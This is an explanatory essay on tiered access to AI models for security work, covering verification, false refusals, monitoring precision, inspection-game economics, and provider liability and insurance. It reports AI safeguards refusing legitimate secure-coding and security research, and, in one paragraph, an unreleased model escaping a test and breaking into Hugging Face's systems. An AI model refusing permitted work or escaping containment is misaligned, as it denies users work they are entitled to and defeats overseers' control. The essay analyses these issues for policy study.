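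Anthropic says users don't need its programme for everyday secure development, such as reviewing code and repairing known flaws. If so, the engineer's problem was a false refusal that a more accurate classifier would have avoided. In poweredbyai.app's *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable*, a security specialist made a similar complaint in June, that Claude Fable 5 treated a request to write secure code as cybersecurity work and passed it to a weaker model. Errors like these push people who do ordinary programming towards a verification programme that wasn't designed for them.

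Verification doesn't end the refusals either. Security professionals complained in July that even verified users could get a full answer one day and a refusal the next, according to InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026). The chief scientist of the security firm NCC Group said this matters because researchers can hardly tell whether a flaw is dangerous without trying to reproduce it. Unreliable access reduces what honest users gain from joining the permissive tier, while the burden of verification stays the same.

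Some professionals have moved part of their work to open-weight models. Crowdfense, a company that develops exploits, uses cloud models mainly to work out how programs function, and does its search for flaws on its own computers to keep its findings private. A previously unknown flaw can be worth hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, and a leak could let criminals use it before anyone fixes it. Storing conversations is meant to deter misusers, but it also creates a serious risk for a company like this.

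In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's usual cloud model refused to help investigate, so the company switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. The switch delayed its response. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* uses this case to argue that defenders need a model whose safeguards they control themselves. Talos notes that Hugging Face could switch quickly because running open-weight models is its business. Most organisations would have lost more time.

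Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, goes further and argues that attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on commercial models that specialised teams monitor. Limits on those models would then mainly burden defenders, so Saxe favours wide access combined with monitoring and a quick response to abuse. Evidence from criminal forums and banned accounts weakens the claim about attackers, since many criminals do use mainstream models. But the proposal doesn't depend entirely on that claim, because q × L may be high even in a tier that anyone can join if monitoring catches misusers quickly enough.

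These complaints can't show how common the problems are, because people whose applications went smoothly have little reason to write about it. Some critics also have a commercial interest. Talos, for example, belongs to Cisco, which sells security products and is one of OpenAI's approved partners. Providers could supply better evidence by publishing how many honest-looking applicants they reject, how long reviews take, and how many approved users they later ban.

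### How the companies have responded

Both companies accept that their safeguards obstruct legitimate work. OpenAI acknowledges its standard safeguards can cause a lot of friction for some life scientists. It trained GPT-5.6-Cyber partly because GPT-5.5-Cyber kept refusing researchers' requests. The share of requests completed rose from 57.3% to 95.0%, which suggests the new model fixed much of that problem for the organisations OpenAI had approved.

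Anthropic says it is still working to reduce false refusals in secure coding. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, it attributed its caution to the fact that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough to release a model like Mythos widely. In August it promised to widen its verification programme and offered $35 million in credits to improve the security of open-source software, according to *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

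Both companies also let approved firms use the models on behalf of others. OpenAI's partners include large consultancies and security companies, and *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) says that access to the models stays with the partner. Under Anthropic's version for managed services, the customer never prompts the model and receives finished work that the firm's staff have checked.

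This arrangement lets a hospital benefit from a permissive model without being verified itself. It also keeps the number of verified users small, which makes them easier to check. The partner still has to establish that the customer owns the systems it wants tested, because a criminal could hire a testing firm and name someone else's network. The arrangement does little for independent researchers, who compete with the partners for customers, or for an engineer who can't afford to hire a consultancy to confirm a one-line fix.

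## How should monitoring be divided between the tiers?

Verification can't stop every misuser from joining the permissive tier, and many never try. A provider therefore has to monitor its users too, but its staff can read only a small fraction of their conversations. If misusers prefer the permissive tier, staff who look there first will find more of them for the same effort. That advantage shrinks if misusers notice and change tiers.

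### What a flag means in each tier

Suppose the provider in the worked example has a detector that flags 90% of misusers and 1% of other users. The detector's precision is the share of flagged accounts that really belong to misusers. Bayes' rule shows how precision depends on who is in the tier:

odds that a flagged user is a misuser = odds before the flag × (90% / 1%)

In either tier, a flag multiplies the odds that a user is a misuser by 90. The permissive tier of the open menu has 600 misusers and 19,490 other users, so a flag raises the odds from about 0.031 to 2.77, a probability of 73%. In the strict tier the odds start at about 0.0004, so a flag raises the probability to only 3.5%.

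| | Misusers | Other users | Misusers flagged | Others flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No menu | 1,000 | 999,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| Open menu, permissive tier | 600 | 19,490 | 540 | 195 | 73% |
| Open menu, strict tier | 400 | 979,510 | 360 | 9,795 | 3.5% |
| Gated menu, permissive tier | 60 | 7,000 | 54 | 70 | 44% |
| Gated menu, strict tier | 940 | 992,000 | 846 | 9,920 | 7.9% |

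The open menu helps because it puts 540 of the 900 correct flags among the 735 flagged accounts in the permissive tier, while the total numbers of correct and mistaken flags stay the same. If staff have time to review 1,000 flagged accounts, they will find about 83 misusers without a menu. With the open menu, they can review all 735 in the permissive tier and 265 in the strict one, and find about 549. But the misusers who stayed in the strict tier are now harder to find. Staff find one in every 28 reviews there, compared with one in every 12 without a menu.

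A gate on the permissive tier removes much of this advantage. It leaves 94% of misusers in the strict tier, where a flag is almost as weak a sign of misuse as it was without a choice of tiers. Verification and monitoring are partly substitutes, because the better a provider is at keeping misusers out of the permissive tier, the less its reviewers can learn from a user's choice of tier.

The 73% figure also holds only if the detector wrongly flags security testers no more often than other people. If it wrongly flagged 10% of people with legitimate dual-use work, precision would be 33% in the permissive tier, 2.6% in the strict tier and 5.8% without a menu. Sorting would still help, but two in three flagged accounts in the permissive tier would belong to innocent people.

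### What the choice of tier reveals by itself

Choosing the permissive tier raises the probability that a user is a misuser from 0.1% to 2.99%. This multiplies the odds by 31, so the choice counts for about a third as much as a flag.

That justifies closer monitoring, such as reviewing a larger random sample of permissive accounts or flagging them at a lower level of suspicion. It doesn't justify banning everyone in the tier, which would remove 32 innocent users for each misuser. The provider must also avoid counting the same evidence twice. If the detector's score already factors in permissive-tier membership, multiplying the odds by 31 and then by 90 will overstate the chance that a user is a misuser.

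Even in the permissive tier, about one flag in four is wrong, so a person should check each flag before the provider bans anyone. Suppose a review costs $20, a mistaken ban costs an innocent user $1,000, and reviewers are always right. Reviewing all 735 flagged accounts costs $14,700 and prevents mistaken bans that would have cost $195,000.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes a more automatic system for a hypothetical developer. It suspends an account after repeated suspicious requests, then warns the user, and bans the account if the requests continue. A person reviews the worst cases and reports them to the authorities. If the detector's errors were independent, waiting for repeated flags would greatly reduce mistaken bans, and precision in the permissive tier would be 99.6% after two flags. But the errors probably aren't independent,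 because a security tester whose work triggers the detector one day is likely to be doing the same work the next.

### The inspection game

Misusers may behave differently if they expect the provider to look for them. Economists call this kind of contest an inspection game. Knowles, Persico and Todd (2001) used one in *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches* to study police searches of cars for drugs.

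In the version that Knowles and colleagues set out in a 1999 draft, a driver who carries drugs gains u if the police don't search the car and loses j if they do. If the police search with probability γ, carrying drugs pays when

(1 − γ)u − γj > 0

The police search when the chance of finding drugs is greater than t, the cost of a search as a fraction of the value of an arrest. If they searched every car, nobody would carry drugs and the searches would be pointless. If they searched none, everyone would carry drugs. The equilibrium lies in between, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour:

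γ = u / (u + j), and the share of drivers carrying drugs = t

For AI models, u is what a misuser gains from harmful help and j is what the misuser loses if caught. A stricter model needs less monitoring because it gives misusers less to gain. Suppose a year of harmful answers is worth $1,000 to a misuser in the permissive tier and $400 in the strict tier, which refuses 60% of the requests, and a misuser loses $9,000 if caught. To make misuse not worth the risk, the provider then has to review 10% of accounts in the permissive tier but only 4.3% in the strict tier.

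In this equilibrium, the amount of crime depends on the cost of searching and not on the penalty, so a harsher penalty lets the police search less but doesn't reduce crime. Searches also succeed equally often in every group the police search, even if one group has much more to gain from carrying drugs. The police search that group more often, so its members carry drugs less often than they otherwise would.

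The evidence came from a highway in Maryland where Black drivers were about 18% of motorists but 63% of those the police searched. In a December 1999 version of the study, Knowles and colleagues reported that police found drugs in 34% of searches of Black drivers and 32% of searches of white drivers. They concluded that these similar rates were consistent with police trying to find as many drugs as possible, without prejudice against Black drivers. Police found drugs in only 11% of searches of Hispanic drivers, which suggests prejudice under their model.

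If AI users responded as the model assumes these drivers do, the gap in precision between 73% and 3.5% would disappear as reviewers moved to the permissive tier and misusers adjusted. It probably won't disappear completely, because the model assumes that everyone would break the law if the risk were low enough, and most AI users have no wish to commit fraud. Misusers also don't know how many accounts a provider reviews.

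### Catching misusers and preventing misuse

Monitoring the riskier group more closely catches more offenders, but it doesn't always prevent more crime. Persico (2002), in *Racial Profiling, Fairness, and Effectiveness of Policing*, worked out when requiring police to search two groups equally reduces total crime. The answer depends on how legal earning opportunities are distributed within each group, because that distribution determines how many people would give up crime if police searched more.

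Dominitz and Knowles (2005), in *Crime Minimization and Racial Bias*, derive a simple rule for police with a fixed budget. Let f(p) be the share of a group that commits crimes when the police search a fraction p of it. When the police search both groups and have minimised total crime,

f′(p) in one group = f′(p) in the other

The slope f′(p) measures how much crime falls when the police search slightly more. If another search would prevent more crime in one group than in the other, the police should move searches to that group. The crime rates themselves do not appear in the rule.

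A provider could increase total misuse by moving reviews to the tier with the higher misuse rate. In an invented example, the strict tier has 900,000 users and 900 misusers, and the permissive tier has 100,000 users and 200 misusers, so the permissive tier's misuse rate is twice as high. Staff review 9,000 strict accounts a year, or 1%, and catch nine misusers. The provider then moves all the reviews to the permissive tier, where they cover 9% of accounts. If each percentage point of review deters 1% of the permissive tier's misusers but 3% of the strict tier's, the number of misusers falls by 18 in the permissive tier and rises by 27 in the strict one. The reviewers now catch 16 misusers a year instead of nine, but the two tiers together have nine more misusers than before.

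This result requires the misuse rates to be fairly close. In the main worked example, the permissive tier's misuse rate is 73 times the strict tier's, so misusers in the strict tier would have to be 73 times as responsive for a random review there to prevent more misuse. For reviews of flagged accounts, they would have to be about 21 times as responsive. If sorting were as weak as among Israeli drivers, a 20% difference in responsiveness would be enough. A provider needs to know how strong the sorting is to tell whether this problem matters.

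Harcourt used the same reasoning in the book *Against Prediction* to argue that police profiling can increase crime. In a review, Shalizi explains that a small rise in the majority's offending can outweigh a large fall in the minority's because the majority has more people. Another reviewer, Moskos, finds the argument more intriguing in theory than in practice.

Evidence from Texas supports that doubt. *Would Eliminating Racial Disparities in Motor Vehicle Searches Have Efficiency Costs?* (Feigenberg and Miller, 2021) studies a well-publicised operation in 2014 that sent many more state troopers to the border region. Stops and searches rose sharply, but the share of searches that found contraband hardly changed, which suggests that drivers didn't carry less of it. If offenders barely respond to monitoring, the policy that catches the most also prevents the most.

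But Feigenberg and Miller also found that troopers searched Black drivers about 160% more often than white drivers stopped at similar times and places, and that these searches were about 15% less likely to find contraband. The troopers could have found more by searching all groups equally. A provider could make the same mistake if it assumed its permissive tier was riskier without measuring precision in both tiers.

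Manski (2005), in *Search Profiling with Partial Knowledge of Deterrence*, offers a rule for authorities that don't know how strongly people respond. Let q be the offence rate at the current level of searching, a the harm from a completed offence, b the cost to society of punishing an offender, and c the cost of a search. If searches stop offences before they do harm, and more searching never increases crime, then searching less than now is a mistake whenever

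c < (a − b) × q

Suppose a − b is $1,000 and reviewing an account costs $20. A randomly chosen account in the permissive tier has a 2.99% chance of belonging to a misuser, so reviewing it is worth about $30 even if the review deters nobody. In the strict tier, the figure is 41 cents for a random account and $35 for a flagged one, so the provider shouldn't cut reviews of flagged accounts either. The rule applies less well to reviews of old conversations, which may catch a misuser only after the harm is done.

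### When monitoring sends misusers to the strict tier

Manski's analysis covers only traits that people can't change, such as race, because offenders could change other traits to avoid a search. This excludes a user's choice of tier, which a misuser can change in a minute.

Suppose the provider reviews flagged accounts only in the permissive tier, and misusers know it. A misuser who is caught loses as much as a year of answers is worth. Innocent users don't worry about reviews. Each misuser makes one harmful request and gets any answer before a reviewer sees it. The rest of the worked example stays the same.

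| Flagged permissive accounts reviewed | Misusers in permissive tier | Misusers caught | Misusers in strict tier | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 0 | 400 | 760 |
| One-third | 300 | 90 | 700 | 580 |
| Half | 150 | 68 | 850 | 490 |
| Two-thirds | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 400 |

The number of misusers caught rises to 90 and then falls to zero, because the remaining misusers leave the permissive tier. The number of harmful requests answered keeps falling because the strict tier refuses most of them, so in this example the fewest are answered when monitoring catches nobody.

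A safety team that wanted to catch as many misusers as possible would stop at one-third. Police may face a similar temptation. *Do Police Maximize Arrests or Minimize Crime?* (Stashko, 2023) found that data from American cities fit a model in which officers try to maximise arrests, and not one in which they try to minimise crime. A provider should therefore be wary of judging its reviewers by how many accounts they ban.

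If the provider also reviewed accounts in the strict tier, checking a sixth of the flagged accounts there and half of those in the permissive tier, it would catch 240 misusers instead of 68. But misusers could no longer avoid review by staying in the strict tier, so 150 of them would return to the permissive tier, and the models would answer 580 harmful requests instead of 490. The extra reviews could still be worthwhile if the misusers they caught would otherwise have continued for years.

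Organised groups can respond to monitoring more deliberately than individuals can. Cotton and Li (2013) modelled a criminal organisation, such as a drug cartel, that chooses recruits whose appearance will attract less attention at a checkpoint. They found that the most effective policy restricts profiling only moderately, and that requiring equal treatment never helps. This suggests that a provider should monitor the permissive tier more closely but still monitor the strict tier.

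The favourable result in the table depends on misusers returning to the strict tier or giving up instead of moving to an uncensored model. Studies of displacement suggest that some would return or give up.

### Lessons from the spam trade

Concentration can also help enforcement when many offenders depend on the same few services. Around 2010, researchers followed links in spam emails and bought some of the medicines, software and imitation watches on offer. Three banks handled payments for more than 95% of the goods advertised. Closing the sellers' accounts at those banks could have stopped most of the trade, at least for a while.

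The spammers' other suppliers were also concentrated, but easier to replace. One company had registered almost 40% of the web addresses, but a new address could cost less than $1. Bulletproof hosts, which are hosting companies that tolerate abuse, charged as little as $30 a month. A new bank account took days or weeks to arrange, and few banks knowingly accepted such business. When the researchers made more purchases over the next four months, only one new bank appeared.

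In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues later studied payments as a weak point of this kind of advertising, which exists only because it makes money. Krebs on Security (2012) reported that well-known brands might be able to fight the trade more effectively with their existing powers than governments could with stricter laws.

Offenders can recover quickly if replacement accounts are cheap. Researchers bought about 120,000 fake Twitter accounts from 27 merchants and used them to build a detector. Immediately after Twitter acted on the results, 90% of newly purchased accounts were already suspended when they arrived, but two weeks later only 50% were.

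A provider's permissive tier is therefore useful for catching misusers only if they have no better alternative. Criminal chatbots that secretly run on commercial models depend on the provider much as the spammers depended on their banks, so the provider can stop the service for all of a reseller's customers by cutting off one account. Payment companies could put similar pressure on websites that charge for uncensored models. Neither providers nor payment companies can stop someone from using a free model they have already downloaded.

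### What monitoring costs innocent users

Monitoring requires the provider to store conversations, including those of innocent users. In the worked example, for each misuser its detector flagged, the provider would store the conversations of 36 innocent users in the permissive tier and about 2,700 in the strict tier. This is a good reason to store more data in the permissive tier, even if both groups value their privacy equally.

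However, a review may do more harm per person in the permissive tier. Half of its users in the example do dual-use work, and their conversations may describe security flaws that their clients haven't fixed. If the detector wrongly flagged 10% of these dual-use users, reviewers would read the conversations of 1,000 people. Users who chose the tier to write adult fiction might find a review more embarrassing than harmful.

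In their 1999 draft, Knowles and colleagues call a search policy fair if people of different races who are otherwise alike face the same chance of a search. Monitoring the permissive tier more closely fails a similar test, because a stranger is more likely to read an innocent user's conversations on that tier than on the strict one. This is less unfair than racial profiling because users choose their tier, provided the company tells them about the monitoring first. But security testers have little real choice if the strict model refuses their work.

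Knowles and colleagues suggest that compensating the group that police search more often could restore fairness without making the searches less effective. An AI company could similarly offer a lower price to users who agree to storage, although a discount won't satisfy a firm whose main worry is a leak.

Anthropic normally requires data storage in its programme for security professionals, but it is preparing a service that will let eligible organisations keep the data on cloud systems they control. This could reduce the risk of a leak from Anthropic, though the customer's systems would then need to be secure. Amazon's Bedrock cloud service doesn't yet support the human review of warnings that the programme normally includes, so only organisations exempt from the storage requirement can use the programme there.

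A provider could reduce the privacy cost further by deleting unflagged conversations quickly, showing reviewers only the flagged part of a conversation, and hiding the user's name until reviewers confirm misuse. But quick deletion hides patterns that develop over months, and a short extract may make a legitimate test look like an attack.

### What the provider can't see

A provider can see most of what happens in its own two tiers. It sees less of customers who are exempt from data storage and of clients who use the model through a security firm. It can't see what its users do with a rival's model or with an open-weight model at home, so nobody monitors the most permissive part of the market.

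Uneven monitoring also distorts the provider's figures for its tiers. Suppose it reviews every flagged account in the permissive tier and a random 10% of those in the strict tier, and misusers don't change their behavior in response to the monitoring. It will catch 540 misusers in the permissive tier and 36 in the strict one, and might report that 94% of misusers chose the permissive tier when the true share is 60%. The provider can correct the error by multiplying the 36 by ten, but only if it chose the strict-tier accounts at random and recorded how many it reviewed.

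Random reviews in the strict tier can also show whether misusers are moving there. If 300 misusers move from the permissive tier, precision in the strict tier rises from 3.5% to 6.0%. A random sample of 1,000 flagged strict accounts would then contain about 60 misusers instead of 35, a difference chance would seldom produce. If the 300 leave the permissive tier and don't appear in the strict one, they have either given up or gone elsewhere. Companies could compare records of banned accounts to find people who moved between companies, but this would reduce privacy further and would miss anyone who switched to a model they run at home.

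## Should the provider of a permissive tier pay for the harm its users do?

The fraudster is the obvious person to pay for a fraud, but victims often can't find him, and if they do, he may have spent the money. The company whose model he used is easier to find and usually richer, so there is a case for making it pay.

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains why lawsuits do little to deter people who can't pay. Someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm can lose only $30,000, so he has no more reason to be careful than if the harm were $30,000. If victims identify such a person only one time in twenty, his expected payment is $1,500, or 1.5% of the harm. He also has little reason to buy liability insurance, because 70% of the premium would cover losses he would never have to pay himself.

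Prison can deter people who have no money, but it is expensive, and the police have to catch them first. One remedy Shavell suggests is to extend liability to someone who has money at stake and can control what the wrongdoer does. For instance, employers may have to pay for harm their employees cause.

### When a company can prevent its customers' crimes

Gatekeeper liability applies this idea to companies and professionals who could have stopped someone else's wrongdoing. *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) gives the example of accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs?* (Hamdani, 2002) extends it to internet service providers, which are easy to identify and punish, and can block a user without the user's cooperation. However, they have trouble telling legitimate from illegitimate activity.

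AI providers are in much the same position. A company that publishes a model's weights has less control, because it can't block anyone who has already downloaded them.

*Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2024) models a platform that can spend money on finding and blocking harmful participants. Its profit formula implies that the platform will increase this effort until

c′(e) = λ(θw − p)

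where e is the share of harmful participants it detects, c′(e) is the cost of detecting slightly more, λ is the share of participants who are harmful, θ is the chance that one of them causes harm, w is what the platform then pays, and p is the price it charges each participant. If w is zero, the right-hand side is negative, so the platform spends nothing on detection. A provider that earns $200 a year from a misuser loses $200 by banning him. If it had to pay for the $1,000 of harm he would do, it would gain $800.

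Hua and Spier conclude that platform liability is unnecessary if wrongdoers can pay for all the harm they do. If they can't, making the platform pay for all the remaining harm may still go too far, because the platform doesn't fully consider what blocked participants lose. Few people would worry about a fraudster's losses, but a provider may also care too little about the honest users it bans by mistake.

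*The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Tuch, 2017) warns that gatekeepers may try harder to escape liability than to prevent wrongdoing, and that they depend financially on the clients they are supposed to watch. An AI provider might, for example, stop storing conversations so that nobody could show it had known about a crime.

### Negligence or strict liability

Under a negligence rule, a provider pays for harm only if it took too little care, while under strict liability it pays however careful it was. Either rule can encourage care, but they affect the level of activity differently. For a provider with two tiers, care includes verification and monitoring, while activity means whether it offers the permissive tier and how many people use it.

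In the worked example, 60 misusers get into the gated tier despite the checks. Under a negligence rule, the provider pays nothing for the harm they do if a court considers those checks adequate, so it has no financial reason to ask whether the tier is worth that harm. Strict liability would give it a reason by making it pay however good its checks were.

A negligence rule also requires courts to decide how much care is enough. Shavell's standard is the level that minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm. Suppose again that a year of answers is worth $1,000 to each user and that misusers who stay out of the permissive tier use the strict one instead. Compared with the open menu, the gate costs honest users about $557,000 a year in lost benefits and prevents 324 harmful answers. The gate is worth requiring only if the average harmful answer does more than about $1,720 of harm, and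 courts will rarely have figures that precise.

Victims may also struggle to prove negligence. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI's complexity can hide what went wrong, and that liability without proof of fault remains a workable alternative. Negligence is probably harder to prove in how a provider trained a model than in how it gated access, since a court can find out fairly easily whether the provider checked its users' identities.

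The main danger of strict liability is that providers will block too much. Hamdani gives the example of Yale University, which blocked the music-sharing service Napster on its network after the band Metallica sued the university. Yale faced the legal risk, while its students got most of the benefit. Auction sites have less reason to overblock, because they lose a commission when they remove a listing.

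By the same reasoning, an AI provider that charges for each request loses money on a false refusal, while one that charges a flat monthly fee may save money on computing. Competition limits the problem if users who are refused too often can leave. Hamdani suggests reducing the penalties under strict liability, but finds that this works well only for companies that lose money whenever they block something. Another option is a negligence rule, under which the law sets how much monitoring is enough.

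Hua and Spier's *Platform Liability Rules* finds that when the victims are bystanders, as in most AI-assisted fraud, a platform that charges a price has more users under negligence than under strict liability. If the platform is free, the number of users is the same under both rules.

Even a negligent provider may pay for only part of the harm. Suppose a court assigns 90% of the blame for a $10,000 fraud to a fraudster with no money and 10% to the provider. If each owes only their own share, the victim gets $1,000. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full $10,000 from the provider. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) favours this rule for negligent users and deployers of generative AI, even if it slows deployment. One objection is that jurors might invent fault to make a company that can pay liable, but the study's experiments with mock jurors suggest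 this is unlikely.

Some providers can't pay for the harm either. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) says this of the young companies that sell much of today's AI legal help. Shavell found that negligence gives such companies a stronger incentive to prevent harm than strict liability does. For example, suppose a company with $1 million has a 10% chance of causing $10 million of harm, and spending $90,000 on precautions would cut the chance to 2%. Under strict liability, the precautions would lower its expected payment from $100,000 to $20,000, which saves less than they cost. Under negligence, the company would owe nothing if it took the precautions, so it would spend $90,000 to avoid an expected payment of $100,000.

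Shavell assumed that care takes effort, not money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that strict liability leads to more care than negligence when care costs money, as filters and reviewers do. But which rule works better may depend on the details, because negligence still works better in this example if the company pays the $90,000 in cash.

### What liability would cost each user

Suppose each harmful answer causes $1,000 of harm on average and the provider pays for all of it. As before, each misuser makes one harmful request, which the permissive tier always answers and the strict tier answers 40% of the time. A misuser therefore costs the provider an average of $1,000 in the permissive tier and $400 in the strict one.

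| | Harmful answers | Users | Yearly charge per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict tier only | 400 | 1,000,000 | $0.40 |
| Open menu, permissive tier | 600 | 20,090 | $29.87 |
| Open menu, strict tier | 160 | 979,910 | $0.16 |
| Gated menu, permissive tier | 60 | 7,060 | $8.50 |
| Gated menu, strict tier | 376 | 992,940 | $0.38 |

With the open menu, the permissive tier's charge is 183 times the strict tier's. This ratio is larger than the 73-fold difference in misuse rates because the strict tier also refuses most harmful requests. With the gated menu, the ratio is about 22.

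These charges assume that nobody changes tier in response, but a charge of $30 would drive every ordinary user out of the permissive tier.

### Who leaves when the price rises

Hamdani (2003), in *Gatekeeper Liability*, argues that making gatekeepers pay for their clients' crimes may drive out only law-abiding clients. A liable gatekeeper will raise its price to cover the risk. If it can't tell honest clients from criminals, both will pay the same higher price, and criminals may be more willing to pay it.

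The table shows where the price would settle if the provider charged each user of the permissive tier an equal share of that tier's liability. The last column assumes, as in the earlier case, that misusers can buy a verified account for $100.

| Harm per harmful answer | Open menu | Gated menu | Gate that misusers can pass for $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider pays nothing | Free: 19,490 honest users, 600 misusers | Free: 7,000 honest, 60 misusers | Free: 7,000 honest, 500 misusers |
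| $500 | $32: 8,419 honest, 568 misusers | $4: 6,796 honest, 56 misusers | $43: 4,846 honest, 457 misusers |
| $1,000 | $80: 6,023 honest, 520 misusers | $8: 6,608 honest, 52 misusers | Closes |
| $2,000 | Closes | $14: 6,279 honest, 46 misusers | Closes |
| $10,000 | Closes | $40: 5,003 honest, 20 misusers | Closes |

With the open menu, the result is much as Hamdani feared. At $1,000 of harm per answer, the charge drives out 69% of honest users but only 13% of misusers, which raises the tier's misuse rate from 3% to 8%. Honest users leave first, as in the death spiral described earlier. Once the harm exceeds about $1,120 per answer, no price covers the tier's liability, and the tier closes.

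If its price has to cover the harm its users do, a permissive tier may close even though it does more good than harm. Each year the tier is worth about $1.05 million to honest users and adds 360 harmful answers, so it is worth having unless each added answer does more than about $2,900 of harm. Part of the problem is that the price covers all the harm misusers do in the tier, although they would have done 40% as much in the strict tier. A provider that charged only for the extra harm could keep the tier open until the harm per answer reached about $1,870, which is still well below $2,900.

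A working gate prevents this collapse. With it, misusers can gain at most $60 from the permissive tier, compared with $140 for people with dual-use work, so a price rise drives out a larger share of misusers. Hua and Spier similarly say that a higher price deters harmful participants if they are less willing to pay than safe ones, and that otherwise the platform has to detect them. In the example, the price never reaches $60, however large the harm, because the last misuser would leave before then, and at least 4,000 honest users stay.

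With a weak gate, the tier closes at a lower level of harm than it would with no gate, because the gate drives out many honest users and few misusers. If misusers can buy their way in for $100, the tier closes once each answer does more than about $650 of harm.

Hamdani also expects liability to make gatekeepers monitor their clients, which would help keep the tier open. The detector from the monitoring example would flag 735 accounts in the open menu's permissive tier, and reviewing them all would cost $14,700. If reviewers stopped the 540 misusers among them before any harm occurred, the tier's liability would fall from $600,000 to $60,000. The price would then settle at about $5, and the tier could stay open until the harm reached roughly $10,000 per answer. Reviews that came after the harm would save much less.

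Liability would not make the provider review every flagged account in the strict tier, because checking all 10,155 would cost about $203,000 and prevent at most $144,000 of harm.

A large provider could also avoid the collapse by spreading the cost over both tiers. At $1,000 of harm per answer, each of its million users would pay 76 cents a year, compared with 40 cents if it offered only the strict tier. Few people would change provider over 36 cents. A company that sells only permissive models has no strict-tier customers to share the cost. If the cost is spread, the price of the permissive tier also no longer discourages anyone from joining, including misusers.

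### If the provider closes the tier instead

A provider may decide that a permissive tier isn't worth the legal risk. Tsoy similarly finds that strict safety regulation can lower profits enough to make an AI provider leave the market. Misusers might then move to an uncensored model with no solvent company behind it, and their victims would have nobody to sue.

In the earlier example of a closure, harmful answers fell from 860 to 560, but the number from the uncensored model rose from 100 to 280. At $1,000 per answer, total harm falls from $860,000 to $560,000, while the harm that nobody can pay for rises from $100,000 to $280,000. The closure prevents some crimes but leaves more of the remaining victims without compensation.

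Honest users lose more than the potential victims gain. The closure prevents $300,000 of harm but costs honest users up to $1.05 million, although the few who move to the uncensored model recover some of that. The balance would change if each answer did $10,000 of harm.

Supporters of liability can reply that a provider could restrict access to its permissive tier instead of removing it. Liability could also cover companies that sell access to uncensored models, since many of these companies have customers and revenue. But it can't do much about a free model that someone runs at home.

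Research on online marketplaces partly supports both sides. *Should Platforms be Held Liable for Defective Third-Party Goods?* (Zennyo, 2023) finds that platform liability can help or hurt consumers, and is less likely to help when sellers can't pay for the harm they cause. But liability also encourages platforms to screen out such sellers, which increases its benefits. Rules that apply only to established platforms may discourage new ones from entering.

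Strict liability is therefore easier to defend for a permissive tier with an effective gate, where honest users stay and the provider has a reason to keep improving its checks. For an open tier, a negligence rule is less likely than strict liability to drive out honest users, and a court can still ask whether the provider should have had a gate.

### What liability insurers are doing

Insurance could make large claims affordable for a provider and ensure that victims get paid. An insurer could also reward safer providers with lower premiums. To cover the charges in the worked example, it would need about $30 a year for each user of an open permissive tier but only $8.50 for each user of a gated one. If it charged both providers the same rate, it would mainly attract the one with the open tier.

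Insurers have instead begun to exclude AI. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance. This insurance covers businesses that injure other people or damage their property. The insurer Berkley introduced an exclusion it calls "absolute", according to the law firm Jones Day (2026). AIG and Great American have also asked regulators for permission to limit their cover, S&P Global reports.

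These exclusions apply to strict and permissive models alike. Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reproduces the standard wording, which defines generative AI as any system that is trained on data and can create content or responses.

It is unclear how many policies will contain the exclusions. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reported in July that insurers were still deciding how broad to make the exclusions. In September, most insurers' policies didn't mention AI, which could lead to disputes over claims (Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*). By November, the exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and most customers hadn't checked their policies for them (Lucas, 2026, *Why your clients probably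 aren't covered for AI*).

Some insurers offer explicit cover for AI, though the law firm Fenwick says exclusions are more common. Testudo, a specialist insurer, entered the market because it expects AI to affect nearly every kind of insurance. None of these accounts describes a policy whose price depends on how readily a model refuses requests, or on whether its provider verifies or monitors users.

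Insurers could base premiums on verification and monitoring more easily than on strictness. They could inspect a provider's identity checks and count how many flagged accounts its staff review, whereas a model's refusals vary with the wording of a request and change with each new version. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that requiring companies to buy insurance tends to make them more careful if insurers can observe their level of care, and less careful otherwise. For example, a provider with full cover at a fixed premium would save money by dismissing its reviewers.

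Insurance may not be able to cover the largest risks. Anthropic warns in the prospectus for its stock market listing that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what the insurance market can cover, according to Sellers's *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (2026). Anthropic's insurance also didn't cover all of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which is a far more ordinary kind of claim.

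Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, wants the American government to help build a market for AI insurance. Without one, a law requiring providers to insure their permissive tiers could shut down even tiers with effective gates, because no insurer would cover them.

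## How does current law treat a provider that offers a permissive tier?

Under American law, a provider isn't automatically liable for its users' crimes, even if it knows that its permissive tier attracts misusers. The provider's legal risk grows if it knows about a particular misuser, promotes the tier for harmful purposes, or leaves out a safeguard that it could easily have included. New European rules make it easier for some victims to sue, but not for those who lose only money, which excludes most fraud victims. Courts have rarely applied these laws to AI models, so the best guides are cases about guns, buses, banks and internet connections.

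### Foreseeable misuse and the duty of care

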